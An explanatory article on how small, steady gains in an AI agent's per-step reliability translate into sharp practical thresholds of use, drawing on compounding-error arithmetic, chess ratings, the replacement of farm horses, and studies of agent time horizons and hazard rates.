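# Smooth capability curves and sharp practical thresholds: how AI agents go from unreliable to useful

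## What is the difference between a smooth capability curve and a sharp practical threshold?

A smooth capability curve shows skill growing without sudden jumps, while a sharp practical threshold is the level of performance at which using a system becomes worthwhile. An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by taking many actions in a row with tools, such as running code or browsing the web. Agents can improve by small amounts from one version to the next, yet users report that an agent is more trouble than it is worth for a long time, and then within a few months they hand it most of a certain kind of work. The questions are how a smooth curve can produce a sharp change in use, and how much of the suddenness comes from the agent itself.

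### One bug fix, three curves

Suppose a customer reports that an online shop charges sales tax twice on some orders, and a developer passes the report to an agent. The agent searches for the code that calculates the tax, reproduces the bug, changes a few lines, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again. Say the job takes 50 steps, where a step is one action whose result later actions build on. Step reliability is the probability that the agent gets one step right, and the step error rate is one minus that probability. The completion rate is the share of attempts in which the agent fixes the whole bug correctly. The developer cares about the completion rate because one wrong step out of 50 may leave the shop still charging the wrong tax.

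The completion rate the agent needs depends on the alternative. The developer could fix the bug by hand in an hour, and a failed attempt by the agent takes time to review and undo. Suppose that for this developer, using the agent is better than working by hand once it completes 70% of such tasks. Then 70% is the reliability threshold for this way of using the agent. A colleague whose better automatic tests reveal a bad fix in seconds might have a threshold of 40%.

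Now let the step error rate halve every year, starting from 8%. If a single wrong step ruins the fix and errors strike independently, the completion rate is the step reliability multiplied by itself 50 times, which gives these illustrative numbers:

| Year | Step error rate | Completion rate | Bugs the developer hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 2% | none |
| 1 | 4% | 13% | none |
| 2 | 2% | 36% | none |
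| 3 | 1% | 61% | none |
| 4 | 0.5% | 78% | all |

The table involves three curves that people often confuse. The first is underlying capability over time, meaning the general skill assumed to lie behind a system's results. Researchers can't observe this skill directly, so they infer it from tests, and the step error rate is only a stand-in for it here. The second is the completion rate as a function of capability, which stays near zero at first, climbs steeply and then flattens as it nears 100%. The third is value to the user as a function of the completion rate.

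At exactly 70%, the developer is indifferent between using the agent and working by hand, so crossing the threshold brings almost no benefit at first. The agent's value is zero while the developer ignores it and starts to rise at the threshold. Usage jumps there, because the developer goes from giving the agent no bugs to giving it all of them. A chart of how much people use agents can therefore show a much sharper change than a chart of the hours they save.

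### Three meanings of "sudden"

Someone who says agents suddenly became useful may mean that results rose steeply. The completion rate went from 13% to 61% between years 1 and 3, which would feel fast to anyone running the tests. But the rise was still continuous, and monthly measurements would have included the values in between.

Or they may mean that a user switched. The developer's habits changed completely between years 3 and 4, yet the completion rate rose by only 17 points that year, less than in either of the two years before. When a user switches depends on where the threshold lies, so the switch need not come when progress is fastest.

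The remaining possibility is a real jump in capability: one new system that lands far above the line its predecessors were on. To tell a jump from a steep slope one needs a yardstick, and a usable one comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a research group's search for breaks in the history of technology. The unit is years. If progress arrives early, how early is it compared with the date on which the old trend would have delivered it? AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation:

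size of the discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years that passed in between

In AI Impacts' example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new device takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large, and adds "robust" where a researcher judged that the new point clearly left an established trend. Growth that merely accelerates, with each step coming a little faster than the last, is not a discontinuity in the strict sense. However, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says that sufficiently fast growth would look much like one to the people living through it.

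Breaks of this kind do happen. Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per weight of explosive by as much as roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, 20 had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and ten events produced a large, robust one. The group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain breaks, so those shares are roughly an upper bound for technology in general. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped set off the present era of AI, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in error rates, though there were only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with.

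The measure depends a good deal on judgement, including the choice of which curve to fit to past progress. Record tonnages of British warships contain eleven moderate discontinuities if one expects linear or exponential growth, and none if one fits a steeper, hyperbolic curve. The measure can also give a low score to a jump with large effects when a technology improves as fast as the imaginary bug-fixer. Suppose the developer's supplier skipped the intermediate versions and cut the step error rate from 8% to 0.5% in a single year. That is four halvings, or four years of progress in one, which makes a discontinuity of three years. The completion rate would rise from 2% to 78%, yet the jump would fall well short of the ten years needed to count as "moderate". To reach ten years, the supplier would need eleven halvings in a year, which would make the error rate about 2,000 times lower. The measure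 is useful for judging whether capability departed from its trend, but it is a poor guide to how large the consequences will be.

### Chess ratings and the grandmaster

Andy Jones described two historical cases of steady progress with a sudden result in *Horses*, a five-minute talk that he gave in the summer of 2025 and posted that December: steam engines overtaking horses and computers overtaking chess grandmasters. Jones, one of the first researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares these cases with his own job, where Claude took over most of the questions that new colleagues used to ask him. In the AI case, the line he calls steady is spending on data centres, which is not a capability curve, so his argument depends on the historical cases.

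Chess is the easier one to check, because a formula connects skill with results. Chess players have Elo ratings, and if a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by d points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as one and a draw as half. Equal players expect 50%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and each further 100 points adds less and less. This is the same flat, steep, flat shape as the completion rate of the agent.

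According to Jones's talk, computer chess improved by 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. A grandmaster in 2000 could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%. At that rate, however, the Elo formula implies that the reversal would take a little over 15 years. An expected score of 90% needs a lead of about 382 points, and 10% means trailing by the same amount, so the computer has to gain about 763 points. In ten years it gains 500, which lowers the grandmaster's expected score from 90% to about 34%.

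Part of the difference may be that the decade was faster than average. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which ranked programs by playing them against one another, had its top program at 2,607 points in 2000 and 3,227 in 2010. That is 62 points a year, enough to take the grandmaster from 90% to about 20%. Nearly half of the gain came in 2008 alone, when the leading rating rose by 303 points. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* counts this as a four-year discontinuity, the only notable one in a record from 1984 to 2018 that has none of ten years or more. (The group's earlier figure for the same jump, a bit over five years of progress, differs mainly by the year that passed in between.)

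Sources disagree about whether the jump was real. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* attributes it to a quirk of the Swedish list, because similar lists don't show it. But AI Impacts quotes an earlier analysis that found large jumps on two other lists at about the same time, with no change of hardware on those lists. The Swedish testers had moved some programs to faster computers just as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and the average program on their list gained 120 points. Most likely, hardware accounts for about 120 of the 303 points and better software for the rest, and both would have made the program a stronger opponent for a human.

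It matters even more which grandmaster one has in mind. Putting the Swedish ratings into the Elo formula gives the following expected scores for an ordinary grandmaster with a rating of 2,550, and for Garry Kasparov at 2,851:

| Year | Top program's rating | Ordinary grandmaster | Kasparov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 2,174 | 90% | 98% |
| 1998 | 2,460 | 63% | 90% |
| 2000 | 2,607 | 42% | 80% |
| 2005 | 2,808 | 18% | 56% |
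| 2007 | 2,935 | 10% | 38% |
| 2008 | 3,238 | 2% | 10% |

The ordinary grandmaster's score against the top program falls from 90% to 10% in 15 years, as the simple calculation predicts. Kasparov's falls that far in ten, partly because of the jump in 2008. Jones's ten years can therefore be right for the very best player, but his starting date cannot, at least on this list, because a human would have needed a rating of 2,989 to score 90% against the top program of 2000, and nobody has ever exceeded 2,882. These scores are approximate, since Elo ratings are strictly comparable only among players who meet each other, and the Swedish association tied its scale to games against humans only in 2000.

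The time the reversal takes also depends on how Jones counts draws. If "win 90%" means outright wins and the other games are all draws, the expected score is 95% and the reversal takes 20 years at 50 points a year. If Jones excludes draws, and half of all games are drawn, the expected score is only 70% and the reversal takes six years.

His main point still holds despite this. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner in 1957 to a rating above any human's in 2006. Against any one opponent, most of the change in results came within 10 or 15 of those years. Chess is a good example of a steep but continuous rise that can be explained without a jump in capability. It is a weaker example of AI replacing people because, as Stafford remarks in *Superhuman intelligence already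 exists*, people still turn up to watch grandmasters even though the chess app on his phone can play at their level.

### Horses, tractors and the price of a switch

Jones describes how horses lost their jobs to engines: "Progress in engines was steady. Equivalence to horses was sudden." By his account, steam engines appeared in 1700 and improved by 20% a decade for two centuries, which compounds to a factor of about 38. This made no difference to horses for the first 120 years, and then 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

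The farm census figures are less tidy. USDA's *Horses and Mules*, a table from the 1959 census of American agriculture, lists 4.3 million horses and mules on farms in 1840 and 25.2 million in 1920, an almost sixfold increase while steam engines were improving. The count then fell to 18.9 million in 1930, 13.9 million in 1940, 7.6 million in 1950 and 3.0 million in 1959. It fell by about 60% between 1930 and 1950, and took from 1920 to 1959 to fall by 88%. The census leaves out animals in towns, but Jones's total for 1920 is 25 million, so he seems to be counting much the same population.

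The number of horses and mules on American farms fell in close to a straight line, so "sudden" describes the decline poorly. Farms lost between 4.7 and 6.3 million of the animals in every decade from 1920 on. The decline looks abrupt only in percentages, because a steady loss is a growing share of a shrinking herd.

Engine efficiency alone cannot explain the timing either. By the 1920s cars were common on American farms, while only 3.6% of farms had a tractor, according to Small Farmer's Journal's *Book Review Mule South to Tractor South*. The same farmer could find an engine worth buying for the road but not yet for the field. Fuel prices, passable roads, the cost of the machine and know-how all affected the decision. Southeast AgNet (2026), which describes the change as gradual, notes that farmers had to learn to maintain and repair engines as well as drive them. The number of tractors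 grew from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954.

Csorba (1959) examined the economics of replacing horses and mules with tractors in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, written for the US Department of Agriculture while the change was still under way. Tractors did more work in less time, and a 1943 study in the South found that for certain operations they cut operating costs per acre by up to half compared with mules. But a farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco usually could not afford a tractor and its implements, and where labour was cheap the mule remained a sensible choice. Farmers gave up mules as small farms merged into larger ones and people found work off the farm. Both changes lowered how good a tractor had to be to be worth having, without improving the tractor itself.

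It seems fair to say that better engines were the underlying cause of the switch and that prices and farm sizes only settled its date, but the date is what Jones's comparison is meant to help explain. If the threshold moves as well as the capability, a forecast of the capability curve will not give the year of the switch. And where thousands of users have different thresholds, many sharp decisions can add up to a slow national decline. Many farms also did not switch all at once. In 1954, by Csorba's figures, about a fifth of American farms had both a tractor and horses or mules. Two years later, two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days in the year, so the number of animals lagged well behind the shift of work to tractors.

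## Why does finishing a long task depend so steeply on each step?

In the sales-tax example, the step error rate fell by 7.5 percentage points in four years while the completion rate rose by 76. The difference arises because every further step multiplies the chance of success by the step reliability, p. If errors are independent and any one of them is fatal, then for a task of n steps

completion rate = p^n

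Here are the completion rates for tasks of three lengths:

| Step reliability (p) | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | practically zero |
| 0.98 | 82% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.995 | 95% | 78% | 8% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 61% |

Someone who tested agents only on ten-step tasks would see a small improvement over the last three rows, from 90% to 99% completion. Over the same rows, agents go from almost always failing the 500-step task to completing it more than half the time.

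Some values in the table repeat. A completion rate of 8% turns up for 50 steps at p = 0.95 and again for 500 steps at p = 0.995, because in both cases an agent that worked through every step would make 2.5 errors on average. When errors are rare, the completion rate depends almost entirely on this average, which is the number of steps times the step error rate (e = 1 − p):

completion rate ≈ exp(−n × e)

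where exp is the exponential function. If the average is one error per attempt, the agent still completes 37% of its attempts, since some attempts contain two or three errors and others none.

### A rule from missile engineering

The formula is much older than AI agents. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) describes how Germany's first ten V-1 missiles, developed during the Second World War, all exploded on the launch pad or fell into the English Channel, even though the engineers had taken great care over the quality of the parts. They called in a mathematician, Robert Lusser, who worked out that if a system needs every one of its components to work, its reliability is the product of theirs. A missile with very many parts can therefore be unreliable even if each part is good.

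People often call this rule Lusser's law, though sources differ on who deserves the credit. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) attributes the underlying theory to Eric Pieruschka, who reasoned that if one element survives with probability 1/x, n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)^n. Engineers more commonly speak of the reliability of a series system, by analogy with a series circuit, where one broken component stops the current.

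The engineering version is more general than p^n because it allows components to have different reliabilities. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the statistics handbook from the US standards agency NIST, states the rule as "add failure rates and multiply reliabilities". Suppose that 49 steps in the bug fix are routine, with an error rate of 0.1% each. The remaining step is to work out why only some orders are taxed twice, which is hard, and the agent gets it wrong 20% of the time. The completion rate is 0.999^49 × 0.8, or 76%. Halving the error rate on all 49 routine steps would raise it only to 78%, while halving it on the hard step would raise it to 86%. An agent can therefore get noticeably better at most steps without becoming much more useful, if it doesn't improve at the step where it usually fails.

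### The longest task an agent can finish

One can also fix the completion rate and ask how long a task the agent can manage. Call the required rate s, so that p^n = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a small error rate, ln(1 − e) is very close to −e, which leaves a formula that is easy to use in one's head:

n ≈ −ln(s) / e

For a completion rate s of 50%, −ln(s) is 0.69, so an agent with a step error rate e of 1% can manage about 69 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for when the chance of an error-free run drops below one half. The number of steps is inversely proportional to e, so halving the error rate doubles the length. At an error rate of 0.5% the agent can manage 138 steps, and at 0.25% about 277.

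Requiring a higher completion rate considerably shortens the tasks an agent can handle. For a completion rate of 90%, −ln(s) is only 0.105, so the agent with a 1% error rate per step can manage ten steps, compared with 69 at a completion rate of 50%. An agent that completes half of its attempts at a task must cut its error rate per step by a factor of 6.6 to complete 90% of them, and by about another factor of ten to complete 99%.

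Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, obtains the same ratios without counting steps. He measures a task's length by the time a person would need for it and assumes a constant hazard rate. This means that each further minute of human work carries the same risk of a fatal failure, given that none has happened yet. The time horizon at 90% is then about a seventh of the horizon at 50%, the horizon at 99% is about a seventieth, and every additional nine divides it by ten. Doubling the length of a task squares the completion rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

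Ord's version has the practical advantage of not depending on how a task is divided into steps. People can disagree about whether running the tests and reading the failures is one step or two. Under a constant hazard rate, an hour-long task has the same completion rate whether it is treated as one block, six ten-minute blocks, or a 20-minute block followed by forty one-minute blocks.

### Longer tasks cross later, but no more abruptly

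The transition width is the amount of improvement that takes an agent from completing 10% of its attempts to completing 90%. By the formula for task length, the agent completes 10% when n × e is 2.30 and 90% when n × e is 0.105. The number of steps is the same before and after, so it cancels out:

2.30 / 0.105 ≈ 22

The step error rate has to fall 22-fold, or about 4.5 halvings, whether the task has 50 steps or 5,000. These figures rest on the approximation for small error rates, but the exact values are close to them even for short tasks:

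| Steps | Step error rate at 10% completion | Step error rate at 90% completion | Fall in error rate | Halvings | Rise in step reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.6% | 1.05% | 20-fold | 4.3 | 19.5 points |
| 50 | 4.5% | 0.21% | 21-fold | 4.4 | 4.3 points |
| 500 | 0.46% | 0.021% | 22-fold | 4.4 | 0.44 points |

A task ten times as long needs one-tenth the error rate per step to be completed as often, which takes about 3.3 more halvings. The longer task therefore becomes feasible later, but once its completion rate starts to climb, it rises just as fast with each halving.

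When progress is measured in halvings of the per-step error rate, adding steps to a task delays the rise in its completion rate and, if anything, stretches it slightly, so the multiplication of errors does not explain why the rise is abrupt. A one-step task involves no multiplication, yet its completion rate goes from 10% to 90% when the error rate falls from 90% to 10%, a ninefold drop, or 3.2 halvings.

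Halving the error rate once can raise the completion rate by at most about 25 percentage points. Doubling the length of a task squares the completion rate, so halving the error rate roughly takes its square root. A completion rate of 4% becomes 20%, 25% becomes 50% (the largest gain), and 81% becomes 90%. If a new version of an agent raises the completion rate on some long task from 10% to 90%, then either the error rate fell 22-fold or the formula does not fit that agent.

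By the same arithmetic, the developer's 70% reliability threshold for the 50-step bug fix corresponds to a step error rate of 0.71%, and the colleague's 40% threshold corresponds to 1.8%. The colleague therefore starts using the agent only 1.4 halvings of the error rate before the developer does.

The curves look very different when people plot completion rate against step reliability, as they often do. On a chart 20 centimetres wide, with step reliability running from 0 to 100% along the bottom, the climb from 10% to 90% completion takes up nearly four centimetres for the ten-step task, nine millimetres for the 50-step task and less than one millimetre for the 500-step task. The 500-step curve is nearly flat for 99% of the chart's width, then rises like a cliff at the right-hand edge, because the improvements that matter most for long tasks take up very little of the axis. Going from 90%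 to 99% reliability and going from 99% to 99.9% both cut errors tenfold, but the second improvement takes up a tenth as much space.

The right axis depends on how agents improve. If step reliability rose by a tenth of a percentage point every year, the 50-step task would take 43 years to go from 10% to 90% success and the 500-step task only 4.4 years, so long tasks would make the transition faster. If the error rate instead halves every year, both take about 4.4 years. The second assumption seems closer to the truth. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has found that this length grows exponentially, and Ord points out that a hazard rate that keeps halving would produce that growth.

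### Slowing gains on steps, fast growth in length

Tests of short tasks can make progress seem to be running out. In the first table, the ten-step completion rate rises by 22 points between the first two rows but by only four between the last two. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this impression can be badly misleading, because a model's gains on single steps can shrink while the length of task it can complete grows exponentially.

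Their argument uses the formula for task length and runs it backwards. Suppose that the longest task a model completes half the time doubles in length every period. What step reliability does that require? Setting n = 2^t after t periods gives p = 2^(−1/2^t), which works out as follows:

| Longest task at 50% completion | Step reliability needed | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 91.7% | |
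| 16 steps | 95.8% | 4.1 points |
| 32 steps | 97.9% | 2.1 points |
| 64 steps | 98.9% | 1.1 points |
| 128 steps | 99.5% | 0.5 points |
| 256 steps | 99.7% | 0.3 points |

Each gain in step reliability is about half the previous one, yet each doubles the length of the task. Close to 100%, the effect of a fixed gain grows with the inverse square of the error rate per step. Raising step reliability from 90% to 90.1% adds less than a tenth of a step to the longest task. The same 0.1-point gain adds about eight steps at 99% and nearly 350 at 99.8%.

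The paper's abstract is a little loose in saying that small gains in accuracy compound into "exponential improvements" in task length. Task length grows hyperbolically with step reliability, as Sinha and colleagues write later in the paper. It grows exponentially over time only if the error rate keeps falling by the same proportion in each period.

The result depends mostly on that condition. Suppose the step reliability of two agents rises by four points in the first year, and the gain halves every year after that. The agent from the sales-tax example starts at 92%, so its error rate halves every year, and the tasks it can complete double in length every year for as long as this continues. The other agent starts at 91% and approaches 99% without reaching it, so its completion rate on a 69-step task never reaches 50%. On the 50-step bug fix, its completion rate levels off at 61%, so the developer,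 who needs 70%, never uses it for these fixes.

A chart of yearly gains would look identical for these two agents. Sinha and colleagues are right that slowing gains don't prove stagnation, but they don't rule it out either. To tell the two cases apart, we have to check whether the error rate is still falling by a similar proportion each year. This gets harder as agents improve, because measuring a low error rate takes a large number of steps.

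The same formula underlies a well-known pessimistic argument about language models, which write their answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If every token carries a fixed risk of an error that the model cannot recover from, a long enough answer is almost certain to be wrong. At a risk of 1% per token, the chance of a fully correct answer falls to half after about 70 tokens, and at 0.1%, after about 700. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the most-cited version of this argument to a 2022 paper by the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

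The arguments of LeCun and of Sinha and colleagues are mathematically compatible. LeCun holds the error rate fixed and lengthens the task, whereas Sinha and colleagues lower the error rate and ask how much longer the task can become. Any agent will nearly always fail if the task is long enough, but a better agent can handle longer tasks before reaching that point. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions whether errors in real systems are independent and impossible to correct.

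### What the formula takes for granted

The formula p^n rests on several assumptions, and when they fail it can overestimate or underestimate the chance of finishing. The simplest assumption is that a task has a fixed number of steps, all of them necessary. But the number depends partly on how well the agent performs. Wang and colleagues observe that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so counting the steps in the record of a bad run overstates the task's length.

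The formula also assumes that every step is equally reliable. Differences between steps cause little trouble when calculating the completion rate, as the example with one hard step shows, because one can multiply the individual reliabilities or use a suitable average. They matter more for the transition width, because the 22-fold figure requires all the steps to improve together. If a single hard step is the only remaining obstacle, the width shrinks towards the ninefold fall of a one-step task. Reliability might also change during a run, for instance because earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, and then a constant p is the wrong description. Sinha and colleagues assume a constant p only for the derivation, and in their own experiments accuracy per step often fell as the task went on.

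The completion rate depends heavily on whether errors are independent. If they are, 50 steps that are each 98% reliable give the formula's completion rate of 36%. With the same step reliability, 98% of attempts succeed if the errors always occur together, because the agent either understands the shop's code or misunderstands it throughout. If the errors never occur together, so that each attempt contains exactly one, every attempt fails. A step error rate of 2% can also mean that the agent slips at random, or that it always fails at one kind of step, which makes up 2% of all steps. Across a large and varied set of tasks, the two may give similar completion rates, but retrying helps only with random slips.

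The last assumption is that any error is fatal. This is easy to relax if e counts only the errors that the agent fails to repair. An agent that makes errors on 2% of steps and promptly fixes three-quarters of them has an effective error rate of 0.5%, which raises its completion rate on the bug fix from 36% to 78%. Better checking can therefore raise the completion rate as much as halving the original error rate twice.

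Evidence on how well the formula describes real agents is mixed. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a curve of the form p^n fitted the decline in success better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), one model completed 72.7% of the 20-part tasks, while independent errors would have predicted about 35%. Lenient grading may explain part of the gap. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a "useful null model", meaning a baseline to compare real agents against.

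## Do real agents fail the way the simple formula predicts?

Real agents follow the formula only roughly. They fail more often on longer tasks, but their average completion rate falls more gently than the formula predicts. Some experiments on single runs find the opposite, with errors becoming more frequent as the run goes on. Much of this conflict disappears when we separate differences between tasks from what happens during a task.

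### A half-life for agents

In May 2025 Ord tested the constant-hazard model on METR's results for 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Under this model, an agent's success rate falls exponentially with task length, with a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon. Ord drew this exponential curve over the measured completion rates of six agents. It fitted some of them better than METR's log-logistic curve and others worse. The log-logistic curve has two adjustable parameters and the exponential has one, so Ord took the rough tie as support for the simpler model. He compared the curves by eye and called for a formal test.

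The model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. Ord also calculated that if horizons double every seven months, tasks of a given length should reach 80% completion about a year after they reach 50%, 90% after about two years, and 99% after about four. Each further nine, such as 99.9%, should take two more years.

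Humans did not fit the model. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also suggested that the mismatch could arise because the human results pool people of different ability.

### The case for a falling hazard

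In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^k)

S(t) is the completion rate on tasks that take a person time t, λ sets the overall rate of failure, and k sets how the hazard changes during the task. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard rises if k is above 1, as in an ageing machine, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, at about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a much lower λ but about the same k.

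The following month, Ord gave up his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a large difference when the work requires high reliability. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours. The log-logistic row assumes that the 80% horizon is one quarter as long as the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

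| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Doublings of the time horizon needed to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 39 minutes | 104 seconds | 4.5 |
| Log-logistic | 30 minutes | 73 seconds | 6.3 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds | 7.4 |

With these round numbers, the 99% horizons from the Weibull and log-logistic curves differ by a factor of 12. With Hamilton's actual fits, they differ by a factor of 20, according to Ord. The log-logistic curve fits slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons. METR does not publish them. Its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that doing so would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could then distort the result.

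The last column is relevant to how sudden the transition looks. The simple formula requires the error rate to fall by a factor of 22, but a Weibull curve requires λ to fall by a factor of 22^(1/k), if k stays the same from one model to the next, as it seems to. For k = 0.6, that factor is about 170, or 7.4 doublings of the time horizon. At seven months per doubling, the transition would take 4.3 years, compared with 2.6 under a constant hazard. A falling hazard would therefore make the transition more gradual than the simple formula suggests.

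### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A falling hazard in METR's data cannot show that agents become less likely to fail the longer they work on a task. METR compares short tasks with other, longer tasks instead of following an agent through a long task hour by hour, and tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours for some agent, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The hazard is constant on every task. The completion rates are then:

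| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Constant hazard, starting from the same average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 34% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 12% |
| 8 hours | 50% | almost 0% | 25% | 1% |

The average falls far more slowly than it would under a constant hazard, so a curve fitted to it will show a falling hazard. The hazard appears to fall only because attempts at hard tasks tend to fail early, leaving mostly attempts at easy tasks. Easy tasks account for 79% of the attempts still free of fatal errors after an hour and 93% after two hours.

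Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 across tasks is compatible with any k of 0.6 or more within each task, including a constant hazard and a rising one. Zhao also simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty, and a Weibull curve fitted to the results had k = 0.53. Hamilton's low values of k are therefore no evidence that single runs get safer as they go on, and Ord's change of mind, if taken as a claim about single runs, went further than the data support.

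There is good evidence that tasks differ in this way. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task, so if GPT-5 had had an even chance of success on every task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of them.

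Retries help less when an agent's chance of success varies between tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third, and has an even chance on the rest. One attempt then succeeds on half of the tasks on average, and the chance that at least one of six attempts succeeds (pass@6) is 66%. With an even chance on every task, pass@6 would be 98%.

Repeated runs can also separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant on each task, doubling a task's length squares its completion rate, and so does requiring two successful runs instead of one. The chance that two runs both succeed should therefore equal the chance that one run succeeds on tasks twice as long, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. The matching length would be more than double if the hazard fell during tasks, and less than double if it rose.

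Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. For the leading models in the newer of two data releases, the median estimate is about 1.4 times the length, which points to a rising hazard. None of Zhao's main analyses found clear evidence of a falling hazard. But the evidence for a rising hazard is fragile. The rise is clear for nine of the ten leading models, but for none of them when Zhao keeps only the tasks that METR timed by having people do them. This reading also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. If long tasks are harder from the start, the same numbers appear without any change in the hazard during a run.

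Hamilton's 7.4 doublings also describe an average over a mixture of tasks, so success on one kind of task can rise faster. In the example, success on each kind of task still rises from 10% to 90% in 4.5 doublings, but the hard tasks get there four doublings later than the easy ones. If better agents only stretch the time scale for every task, Zhao's median estimate implies that a single task takes only about 2.3 doublings to go from 10% to 90%. The developer who wants only tax bugs fixed could then see much faster improvement than an organisation that gives an agent all sorts of work.

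### When errors breed errors

Researchers study what happens during a run by using artificial tasks in which they can check every step. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning first, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

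The researchers then rewrote the record of the earlier turns to find out why. When they gave a model an invented history with no mistakes, any drop in accuracy at turn 100 had to come from the length of the conversation. When they planted wrong answers in the history, they could also measure the effect of past mistakes. With a clean history, the smaller models still lost accuracy as the conversation grew longer, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. Planted mistakes reduced accuracy in both large and small models, and more mistakes reduced it further. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and think it may arise because language models learn to continue a text the way it began.

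Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Removing the history reduced it in the other models. Most current agents reason before they act, so self-conditioning may be less of a problem for them, although the paper also reports it in more realistic agent tests.

Self-conditioning does not change the chance of a flawless run, which the formula calculates, because such a run has no earlier mistakes to cause later ones. It lowers the chance of finishing the task when the agent could otherwise have repaired its first mistake, because that mistake makes others more likely.

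Self-conditioning also makes average step reliability a poor predictor of task success. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right until its first mistake and 50% afterwards. It completes a 50-step task without a mistake 61% of the time. Its average step reliability over all runs is only 89%, because it gets half its steps wrong after a first mistake. The simple formula would turn that average into a predicted success rate of about 0.3% (0.89^50).

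*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* tested nine models, most of them small or older, and found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, which it describes as a rising hazard. But it also found that agents rarely recovered from a first error. The later steps therefore include more runs that have already gone wrong, which would lower average accuracy even if the risk of a first error never changed.

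The study's most striking results come from a task in which the agent must inspect each link in a chain to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B completed every chain of four links, 87% of chains of eight and 13% of chains of 16. If the hazard were constant, 87% at eight links would imply 76% at 16, so completion on this task fell faster than the formula predicts. Elsewhere the study misapplies the formula. It projects a 42% completion rate for eight-step tasks from an average step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.

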